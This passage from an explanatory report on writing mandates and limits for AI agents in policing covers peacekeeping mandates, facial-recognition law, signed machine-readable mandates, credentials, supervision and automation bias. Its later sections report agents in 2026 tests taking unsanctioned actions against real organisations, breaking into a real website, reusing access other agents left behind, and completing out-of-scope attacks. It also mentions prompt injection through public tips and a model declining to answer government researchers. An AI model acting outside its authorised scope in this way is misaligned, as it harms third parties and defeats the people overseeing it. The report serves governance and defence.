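A mandate can also fail because it contains too much. *Mandate fragmentation* is the degree to which a mandate contains many dissimilar tasks. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Security Council to stop issuing mandates "that look like Christmas trees". Blair and colleagues tested whether such mandates are carried out less fully.

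They studied 12 missions in ten African countries, using data for 1998 to 2016. One dataset records the tasks in Security Council resolutions, and another records the activities in the Secretary-General's progress reports. From these the researchers calculated each mission's process performance month by month, counting a task if the mission implemented it or assisted with it. They sorted the tasks into security (such as disarmament), peacebuilding (such as running elections) and cross-cutting work (such as protecting children). The fragmentation index is

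F = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

where each s is the share of tasks in one of the three groups. If all the tasks belong to one group, F is 0. If they are spread evenly over all three, F is about 0.67. In 2015 the mission in South Sudan had ten tasks, half in security and half in peacebuilding, so F was 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Liberia's mission had 17 tasks, but 13 of them were in peacebuilding, which gives an F of no more than 0.39. The Liberian mandate was longer and still less fragmented.

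The researchers compared each mission with itself over time, removed the effects of shocks that hit all missions at once, and controlled for things like troop numbers and national income. Fragmentation had a strong negative correlation with performance on peacebuilding tasks, and a weak negative correlation with performance on security tasks that was not statistically significant. Blair and colleagues suggest that civilian staff who organise elections depend on soldiers for transport and protection, while soldiers can do most security work alone.

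Missions did less peacebuilding where there was more fighting, mainly when the government was responsible. They did more of their security tasks when rebels were violent, but fewer when government forces were. Peacekeepers need the host government's consent, so they may be reluctant to confront it.

These correlations could be misleading if the Council writes sprawling mandates for collapsed states, where every task is hard. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the suspected cause and should affect the result only through it. For each mission, they used the average fragmentation of all the other African missions' mandates. The Council seems reluctant to run many complicated missions at once, so when the other mandates are complicated, a given mission's mandate tends to be simpler for reasons unrelated to conditions in the country. The negative result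 for peacebuilding persisted, and the one for security became slightly positive but was still not significant.

Blair and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, though they think the methods together support a causal reading. However, missions may compete for the same scarce election and legal experts, in which case complicated mandates elsewhere would hurt a mission directly. That flaw would probably make fragmentation look less harmful than it is. More seriously, part of the instrument's correlation may be arithmetic. In any one year, the mission with the most fragmented mandate has the lowest average among the other missions, and to that extent the instrument repeats the original comparison instead of checking it. The sample is also small, at ten countries. The progress reports come from the UN itself, although the researchers argue that missions with fragmented mandates would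 be the most likely to exaggerate progress, which would hide some of the effect.

Only part of this applies to software. An AI agent has no rival departments fighting over budgets, so one of the main explanations for the result does not apply. But a council still has more trouble monitoring ten unlike activities than ten similar ones, whoever performs them. Tasks can also conflict. UN peacekeepers in Cambodia had to disarm the factions and hold elections, but some factions were unwilling to disarm because they could lose power in an election, and the mission eventually suspended disarmament. A city that wants drones for emergencies, patrols and building inspections would be wise to write three mandates, and to rank the tasks if they share aircraft.

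### Discretion over whom to look for, and where

The Court of Appeal for England and Wales also examined what a police mandate for technology must contain in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, decided in August 2020. The case concerned live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to two deployments in Cardiff, one on a shopping street and one outside a defence exhibition where he was protesting. He was not on a watchlist, and the system was designed to delete unmatched people's biometric data almost immediately.

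Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with someone's private life only "in accordance with the law", and the law has to be clear enough to prevent arbitrary interference. South Wales Police relied on data protection legislation, a national code for surveillance cameras and its own policies. The judges found that these left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One watchlist category in effect covered anyone the police wanted intelligence about. The policies also gave no real criteria for choosing a location, such as reason to think someone on the list would be there.

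The court rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, because they affected him only slightly. But it found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex. The judges did not require a new Act of Parliament, so the force could fix the problem of discretion by writing a tighter policy.

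The case concerned officers' discretion, but an AI agent that picks its own search targets would raise the same problem more acutely. If the mandate does not specify whom to look for and where, the software will decide both, and there may be no officer who can explain the choice to a court.

The European Union has gone further than the Court of Appeal. Article 5 of its AI Act starts from a ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places and then permits a closed list of purposes:

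- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use beforehand, and each use must be limited in time, area and the people it covers. In an urgent case the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and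 register the system, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on the system's output alone. The police cannot use the system at all until their member state passes a law permitting such use, and that law can be stricter.

The 24-hour rule shows that an emergency power can be flexible and still have a definite limit, which the detention power in Haiti lacks. But the list is less strict than it looks, because a terrorist threat only has to be "foreseeable" and police who search recorded video afterwards face lighter conditions. Critics of the Act can fairly argue that the difference between live and recorded footage matters little to the person filmed.

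### Rules for police robots and votes by elected bodies

Facial recognition is one function. The Policing Project has drafted ten rules for police robots in general, including drones:

1. Lawmakers specify what police may use robots for, and police may not reuse the data for other purposes.
2. Lawmakers decide which data a robot may collect, how long police may keep it and what analysis they may run on it.
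3. Police record and disclose the purpose, incident, data and outcome of every deployment.
4. Police announce in advance where patrol robots will go and why, unless they document a significant reason for secrecy.
5. Human operators decide where a robot goes and how it deals with people.
6. Only human operators who identify themselves hold two-way conversations through a robot.
7. Suitable officials, such as a state attorney general, audit the programme routinely.
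8. An appropriate body sets minimum standards of physical safety, with independent testing, and vendors supply data to support their claims.
9. Vendors keep the means to disable robots that a force uses unlawfully or in breach of the terms of service.
10. Lawmakers provide for enforcement, for example by letting people sue or by creating an oversight body that can compensate them.

The first six belong in a mandate. The others need people outside the police force, and the ninth carries a risk as well as a benefit. A vendor that can disable a robot over a breach of its terms could also disable it during a dispute about money. A city would want a judge or an auditor to confirm the breach first, unless someone is in danger.

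Unlike a peacekeeping mandate, the rules have no end date or measure of success. The Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework*, a preliminary draft, partly addresses this by requiring approval before deployment, an assessment of benefits and risks, and later reports on whether the system met its goals.

California's Assembly Bill 481, the law behind San Francisco's votes on lethal robots, already makes an elected body the issuing authority. It has been in force since 2022 and covers buying and using "military equipment", which includes remotely piloted aircraft and ground vehicles, so even an unarmed camera drone can count. A police force must publish a draft policy at least 30 days before its governing body's public hearing. The policy must state the equipment's capabilities, authorised uses, cost, training, legal rules, oversight and complaints procedure. The governing body may approve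 it only if it finds, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians. The force must then report every year and hold a public meeting, and the governing body decides whether to renew its approval.

The 30 days would have addressed the St. Louis mayor's complaint about the short review time. San Francisco's board still reversed itself within a week, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that members will think a policy through before approving it. Elected approval can also be unpopular. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened a separate city ordinance so that police could use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it.

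A larger difficulty for AI is that Assembly Bill 481 is organised around types of equipment. If a vendor's update lets a drone choose its own search area, the city still has the same number of drones, and officials may not realise they need a new vote. Approval would work better if it were given for a specific level of autonomy and lapsed when that level changed.

### Mandates that software can read

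Ordinary policies are written for people, but several proposals from 2026 would also give an agent's mandate a form that software can check. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) models its mandate on the Italian law of agency. The mandate identifies the principal and the agent, including the agent's model version. It states what the agent may do, under what conditions and between which dates, and whether the agent may pass tasks to other agents. The principal signs the whole file digitally, so any alteration can be detected.

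Each permission specifies a tool, limits on how the agent may use it, a quota, and one of three classes. "Auto" means the agent may go ahead, "confirm" means a person must approve first, and "forbid" means the agent may not take the action. When the agent tries to act, a program outside the AI model looks for a matching permission and returns "permit", "escalate" or "deny". The program denies anything the mandate doesn't cover. If the agent delegates to a second agent, the second mandate can only be narrower, and "confirm" can never become "auto" further down the chain.

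*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar signed mandate, which lists permitted actions, actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. Every request also carries a marker showing whether the agent is acting within its mandate or a human approved that specific action, which is useful in later inquiries.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) uses three similar tiers of authority and adds three requirements that lawyers may not think of. The first is a stop condition, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, because an agent without one may keep trying. The second is a rule for change: a new model must pass tests of whether it stays within its authority, as well as tests of its accuracy. The third is that the owner must state in advance how much better the agent has to be than the existing method. In the paper's example, a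 hospital agent has to cut discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the power to revoke a mandate from the power to shut an agent down. A police department might be able to revoke the mandate, while the vendor, which runs the servers, can shut the agent down. A mandate should therefore specify who holds each power and what happens to work in progress. Racioppi's system blocks further actions when it can't confirm that a mandate is still valid. But a drone at 100 metres can't simply stop, so it needs standing permission to fly home and land.

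All four proposals are either still on paper or being built. Racioppi has published an evaluation plan but no results, and Arora and colleagues developed their scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners. Nobody has shown that such mandates make agents safer in police work, but they do require drafters to decide questions that an ordinary policy can leave vague.

### A one-page mandate for a drone dispatch agent

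The following mandate is for an imaginary city whose agent sends camera drones to emergency calls. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Issuing authority | The city council, by public vote. The police chief signs the machine-readable version. |
| Delegate | The dispatch agent, in the model version named in the signed file. |
| Task | Give responding officers a live picture of an emergency. No other task. |
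| May do alone | Send one drone to the address of a call that a human dispatcher has coded as a shooting, stabbing, fire, serious crash or drowning; choose the route; return to the dock. |
| Must ask first | Send a second drone; go more than 200 metres from the address; follow a person or vehicle. The duty commander answers. With no answer in 30 seconds, the drone stays where it is. |
| May never do | Identify faces, read number plates, speak to anyone, carry a weapon or pass tasks to another agent. |
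| Rules of engagement | The agent has no power to use force and may not recommend force or arrest. |
| Size | Six drones and at most 40 flights a day. |
| Place | Inside the city limits. The camera faces the horizon until the drone reaches the address. |
| Duration | Twelve months. The mandate then lapses unless the council votes again. |
| Data | Police delete video after 15 days unless it is evidence or someone has complained about the flight. |
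| Reporting | Police publish the time, reason and outcome of each flight within a day. The council gets a quarterly report that includes refused requests. |
| Measures of success | In at least 15% of flights, an outside reviewer finds that the picture led to faster medical help or a smaller police response. Injuries at these calls do not rise. |
| Conditions for ending | Authority to launch stops if logging fails, the model changes or a drone breaks a limit. The chief can suspend the mandate at once and the council can revoke it. Drones in the air fly home. |
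| Conflicts | If two instructions conflict, the agent follows the narrower one and alerts the duty commander. |

The first permission translates easily into Racioppi's form. The tool is the launch command, the call code has to be on the list, the class is "auto" and the quota is 40 a day. A stabbing at a city address produces "permit". A request to follow a man running from the scene produces "escalate". A complaint about loud music produces "deny", so the city can't drift into low-risk flights, as Chula Vista did, unless somebody changes the mandate or the call codes.

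Some parts of a mandate are hard to translate into Racioppi's language of limits, which he deliberately keeps simple, with little beyond lists, exact matches and numerical ranges. It can't describe an irregular city boundary, so another program would have to determine whether an address is inside the boundary and send the result to the checker. It can't express the measures of success at all. The city would therefore have two documents, and somebody has to check that they agree. If they differ, the text the council voted on should prevail.

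The mandate also depends on honest inputs. If a dispatcher who wants a drone over a noisy party codes the call as a stabbing, the checker will find every condition met and permit the flight. Racioppi acknowledges that his limits restrict an agent's authority but can't supply judgement. An auditor could detect the false code by comparing the code at launch with the one recorded when officers closed the call, and the quarterly report should include that comparison.

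The line that lets the agent launch alone is the most debatable. The Policing Project's fifth rule would require a person to take part in that decision. The argument for an exception is that a dispatcher has already classified the call and the drone only flies to a fixed address, much as an automatic device would. A council that finds this unconvincing can move launches to "must ask first". This would delay each flight by some seconds, and the council could count how often the duty commander refused during the first twelve months.

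## Limits built into the system

The drone mandate at the end of the last section bars the dispatch agent from ever reading number plates. An officer given that rule knows it is an order and that breaking it could end her career. A language model receives the rule as text, along with the call record, the map and everything else it reads while working. Its training makes it likely to comply, but it could still break the rule as long as it has a working login for a plate database.

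Other text the agent reads can also lead it to break the rule. If the agent reads tips from the public, someone can send a tip worded as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in the company's own automated tests, up from 96.23%. At that rate, about two attacks in every thousand still succeed.

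Limits are more dependable when they are enforced outside the model. In one version, which Safin and Balta call "tool fencing", the tool checks every request and rejects any that is out of bounds, so the limit holds even if the model doesn't follow it. For example, a drone's flight software could reject any destination outside the city. Engineers still need the written rule to know what to build. Arora and colleagues complain that developers often leave decisions about an agent's authority in prompts and tool settings, which makes those decisions hard to audit.

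### What each limit stops and lets through

The table applies the main kinds of technical limit to the imaginary city's dispatch agent.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Logging in to plate or custody databases | Misuse of the records the login does open | Police IT staff, following the mandate |
| List of permitted tools and data | Using the drone's loudspeaker | Filming the wrong garden with the permitted camera | The department; the vendor builds it |
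| Place | Flights outside the city | Intrusive flights inside it, or any flight if the position signal is wrong | The council and the aviation regulator |
| Time | Hovering for an hour after the call has closed | Anything done while the call is open | The council; the duty commander for one call |
| Cap on actions | A 41st flight in one day | Forty bad flights | The council |
| Separation from other networks | Contact with outside websites and unrelated police systems | Anything that travels over the links the task needs | Police IT staff and the hosting company |
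| Expiry | Use of authority that nobody has renewed | Misuse before the expiry date | The council for the mandate, IT staff for each login |
| Revocation | New actions after somebody spots a problem | Damage already done, and drones already in the air | The police chief or the council |

The most important limit is on credentials, because an agent can't use a system it can't log in to. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks they propose "just-in-time" access, which lasts only for the immediate task and may also need a person's approval. The dispatch agent's access to a drone's camera could start when a dispatcher codes a call as a stabbing and end when the drone lands, so a stolen login would be nearly useless between calls.

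Narrow credentials don't help much if an outsider tricks the agent into misusing its legitimate access. Computer scientists have called this the "confused deputy" problem since the 1980s. The database receives a valid login and can't detect that a malicious tip prompted the request. Narrow credentials do still reduce how much the outsider can get.

Safin and Balta describe a public body that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right office. Its engineers blocked the agent from changing any records outside that job, but it could still send a document to the wrong office. The engineers relied on recipients to notice these mistakes. For changes that are harder to undo, Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent can only create a draft and a separate step makes it official. A police force's AI agent could then propose a name for a wanted list,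 but the name would not appear on the list until an officer confirmed it. Safin and Balta have yet to test these tactics across deployments.

A cap on actions is crude but useful, because the number of actions is the only term in the formula for expected harm that a principal can set exactly. The error rate and the share of errors that staff catch are always estimates. The cap must apply to all copies of the agent together, because five copies that each count their own flights could make 200 a day under a limit of 40. The cap can also block a flight to a drowning late on a busy day, so a human pilot should be able to launch after the agent reaches its limit.

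Revocation is only useful if it is fast. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an automatic "circuit breaker" that cancels an agent's permissions when a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour. A false alarm would ground the drones, perhaps during a real emergency. A city can accept that for a camera drone, since officers are on their way anyway. The same shutdown would be much riskier for a system that officers relied on for their own safety.

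### Passing work to another agent

An agent that hands part of its job to another agent should pass on no more authority than it has, and usually much less. Tomašev and colleagues call this "privilege attenuation". In symbols:

authority passed on ⊆ authority held ∩ authority the subtask needs

When one agent delegates a subtask to another, the second agent may receive only permissions that the first one holds and the subtask requires. Suppose the dispatch agent asks a mapping agent for a route. The mapping agent needs the address and a map of the airspace. It doesn't need the caller's name or the ability to launch anything, so it shouldn't receive them, even though the dispatch agent has both. This limits the damage if an attacker takes over the mapping agent.

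Racioppi's signed mandates apply the same principle, but an agent also has to divide its quota among its helpers. If an agent with a quota of 40 flights gives each of three helpers a quota of 40, the helpers can make 120 flights in total, even though none of them has more authority than the agent.

A second weakness is that permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. One agent may be allowed to read where a phone has been, and another to look up who owns it. Neither can track a named person, but an agent that receives both answers can. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that malicious users can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Someone therefore has to check what the whole chain of agents can learn and do.

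They also propose "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions that an agent may grant to the agents it delegates to. An agent can be good at a task but bad at judging which other agents to trust, so it might have to ask an outside checker before delegating. For long delegation chains, they suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. A police force would probably want the second option, since an agent can't pay damages.

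All of this is a proposal. Many of its parts, such as giving each user the least access necessary, are long-standing practice in computer security. But Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of the permission scheme, and nobody has measured how well attenuation holds when AI agents negotiate with each other under pressure.

### Agents that left their scope in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a simulated hacking exercise in July 2026, run 122 times with internet access open and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations,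 according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

AISI found no resulting harm in its own case, and its conditions were far more permissive than those of ordinary use. The rate also varied a lot between models. Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models had none in 44 runs.

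The agents that left their scope in the AISI incident had incomplete orders. OpenAI (2026) explains that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. These flaws can't be the whole explanation, because agents also left their scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

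OpenAI describes another case, in which the testing company Irregular told models they had no internet access when a configuration mistake had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. An instruction couldn't have prevented this, because the model had false information about its surroundings. A working technical barrier would have, but Irregular thought it already had one. Technical limits therefore need testing too, for instance by trying to reach an outside website before the agent starts work.

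Developers hope that better training will make these barriers less important. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. In a later AISI test, however, a pre-release Astra with its cyber filters off completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of fully simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

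Both results can be right, because a more capable model may act outside its scope less often in everyday coding and still finish an attack more often when it tries one. A police force shouldn't infer from either result how an agent would behave with a patrol drone, and should build limits that would hold even if the agent were worse than its predecessor.

### Small chances and many runs

Even a very reliable agent will probably leave its scope at some point if it runs often enough. If each run has a probability p of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n runs is

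1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 0.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The imaginary city's agent, at 40 flights a day, would reach 1,000 runs in 25 days. To keep the chance of any breach in a full year below 5%, it would need a breach rate of about one in 285,000 runs. A police department couldn't establish a rate that low by watching a pilot programme, so it has to make sure that any breach can do little harm.

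The calculation assumes independence, but copies of one model may not be independent. They have the same training and usually the same instructions, so an unusual situation that confuses one copy is likely to confuse the others. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure. Copies can also affect each other directly. In the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and OpenAI's model reused access that another company's agent had left behind. Nobody had delegated that access to the agents that used it. The 10 runs AISI counted were therefore not independent.

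Correlation changes how breaches are distributed but not their average number, which is one per 1,000 runs in this example. If the runs are independent, the city has a 63% chance of at least one breach but a less than 1% chance of more than four. At the opposite extreme, where all the copies fail together or not at all, it has a 99.9% chance of no breaches and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 at once. A city may go years without trouble and wrongly conclude that its agent is safe.

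Caps that cover all copies help against this kind of failure because they don't depend on any copy behaving well. Using two different models to check each other should help somewhat, although the AISI case shows that problems can spread even between models from different companies.

### Limits set by the supplier

The company that supplies an AI model usually sets its own limits, including written terms of use. These terms bind the customer legally, but they stop misuse only if the customer respects them or the supplier can see what the customer is doing. The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block them, or cut off the customer's access. Filters are more selective than cutting off access, which ends legitimate uses along with misuse.

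The customer may have little control over these limits. A supplier can relax its filters for one client, as both companies did for AISI, or tighten them in an update. Governments can also intervene. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the US Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. A foreign police force that depended on one of those models might have lost access to it for 18 days.

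The Policing Project wants vendors to keep the means to disable robots that a police force misuses, but the US defence department has treated a supplier's continuing influence over its product as a security risk.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

In July 2025 Anthropic was one of four American AI companies to sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with the defence department. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

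President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

In August, a federal judge in California found the supply chain risk designation of Anthropic under one law to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1. The department can therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

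Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because the full court had reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

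The government's main argument is about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Department of War feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The department pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had opposed as a breach of its terms. The majority found the fear reasonable and held that the law doesn't require a supplier to be hostile, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

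The court was also concerned about control after delivery. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. The firm notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. By the court's reasoning, almost any supplier of a modern AI model could count as a risk, since nearly all train and update their own products.

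Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which the department and its contractors exist to do. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account, and the department could hardly use the product under them. If the court's account is complete, most military uses were still available. The same article reports that the department used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

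Anthropic gave a separate reason for each limit. Harris and Cho quote its view that current models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It also believes mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It argues in court that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

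Seventeen former national security officials, who served under both parties, support the company's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the department announced its decision before finding reasons for it. They also fear that AI companies will stop building in safeguards if the department can blacklist them over any safeguard it dislikes.

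A manufacturer's limit on using its model to control weapons should be treated differently from its limit on domestic surveillance. The weapons limit largely concerns whether the product is reliable enough, and the manufacturer knows things about the product that the buyer doesn't. Manufacturers often refuse to sell goods for unsuitable purposes, and a buyer who disagrees can test the product or go elsewhere. But a company has no special authority to decide whether a government may watch its own population, because that is a question about rights. A company that refuses to support surveillance today could also agree next year under new owners.

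The department is right that a private supplier shouldn't have the final say on surveillance. But where the law is out of date or doesn't address a use, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the agency that wants to use the tool, not to the public. A legislature could settle the matter by writing a limit into law. Until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits in place.

A city council is in a weaker bargaining position than the Pentagon because a large AI company can easily do without its business. Before signing, the council can still ask for a list of the supplier's own limits on the agent and for notice before any of them change. It should also keep enough trained pilots and dispatchers to do the work if the supplier switches the agent off.

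## How people supervise an agent while it works

Technical limits can't stop a dispatch agent from filming the wrong garden with a camera it is allowed to use. A person has to catch that kind of mistake, and the people who might catch it see very different things.

### Five layers of supervision

| Layer | What the supervisor sees | Time to decide | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | One proposed action and the reason given for it | Seconds to minutes | Refuse or change the action |
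| Supervision with power to stop | Live video or a map of several actions | Seconds | Halt an action under way |
| Review by a commander | Logs, complaints and a sample of cases | Hours to weeks | Change the settings or suspend the agent |
| A judge's warrant | A written application from the police | Minutes to days | Refuse or narrow a search or arrest |
| Outside inspection | Records of many cases, and interviews with staff | Months | Publish findings and, if the law allows, end the programme |

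Prior approval gives a supervisor the most control over a single action, but the supervisor can judge only from what the screen shows. If a request to follow a man reads "suspect running from scene", the duty commander can't tell whether he is a frightened witness instead. Approving actions one at a time can also hide a bad pattern. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city platform that sends more patrols wherever the police have recorded more incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents, which leads the platform to send still more patrols. Each patrol looks reasonable, so an official approving them individually would have no reason to refuse any. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for holding people accountable for such outputs when the important choices were made earlier, in setting the system's objectives.

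A supervisor's power to stop an agent is useful only if the supervisor can react in time. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres if its supervisor takes ten seconds to notice a problem and respond. A stop button is nearly useless for a database query, which finishes before anyone can react. A force could instead hold the query's result for a minute before passing it to officers. It should also be clear who may stop the agent, which is not always the case in UN missions, where contingents also answer to their own governments.

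A commander who reads a month of logs can notice that a third of the flights went to one housing estate, a pattern nobody watching a single flight would see. The commander can then change the rules, but can't help residents the drones have already filmed.

Judges are independent of the police but know only what is in the warrant application. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July 2025. Facial recognition software had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and she had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time. The authorities obtained a warrant anyway. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. If software identified the suspect, the warrant application should therefore say so and list what officers did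 to confirm the identification.

Outside inspectors can compare many cases, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that, as the most distant layer of oversight, they notice harm to individuals late. It recommends combining layers according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision in high-value cases and those involving vulnerable people. *Policing in a digital age* (Kirchmaier and O'Connell, 2026) adds that overseers need their own funding, technical expertise and the power to restrict what the police use a system for.

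### What 333 hours of checking means

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 alerts and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts without a break. If that many arrive every day and the force has four reviewers, they have less than 12 seconds for each alert.

A force in this position will probably check only some of the alerts, either a random sample or those that look riskiest. A random 5% sample contains 500 alerts and takes under 17 hours to check. If 1% of all the alerts are wrong, the sample will include about 5 of the 100 errors, and the other 95 or so will go unchecked. Random sampling is therefore more useful for estimating the error rate than for catching errors, and even the estimate is imprecise. Finding 5 errors in 500 alerts is consistent with a true error rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

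Random samples are especially likely to miss rare or concentrated errors. If three of the 10,000 alerts would send armed officers to the wrong address, a 5% sample has an 86% chance of missing all three. If the software makes 20 errors about one neighbourhood, the sample has a 36% chance of missing all of them.

Checking alerts by risk protects people better, because reviewers spend their time on those that could lead to a stop or an arrest. But if the force ranks alerts by the software's confidence, reviewers will never see its high-confidence errors. Someone also has to decide what counts as risky, and the people affected may disagree.

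It is more sensible to check every alert that could lead to a stop and a random sample of the rest. If 400 of the 10,000 alerts could lead to a stop, checking each for five minutes takes 33 hours. Sampling 300 others adds 10 hours and shows whether the risk ranking is missing anything. A force that can't staff these checks should have the agent produce fewer alerts.

### Experiments on automation bias

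These calculations assume that reviewers look carefully at what they check. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It includes following bad advice and missing a problem because the machine gave no warning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

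In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested people closer to security work: 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet made a choice, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change the answer. Some of the advice, chosen at random, was wrong. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an identical experiment in nine countries.

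In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust. Judging by the total number of trials, it seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right, and the researchers say they can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

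Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison can't establish this because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests good judgement. Young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

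Work conditions also affect how well people supervise an agent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, and the studies with similar conditions that did find a bias found a much weaker one. Many of the others used paid online workers, who earn more by working quickly. These results are encouraging for police reviewers, but may not apply if reviewers have only 12 seconds per alert.

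### How well people check face matches

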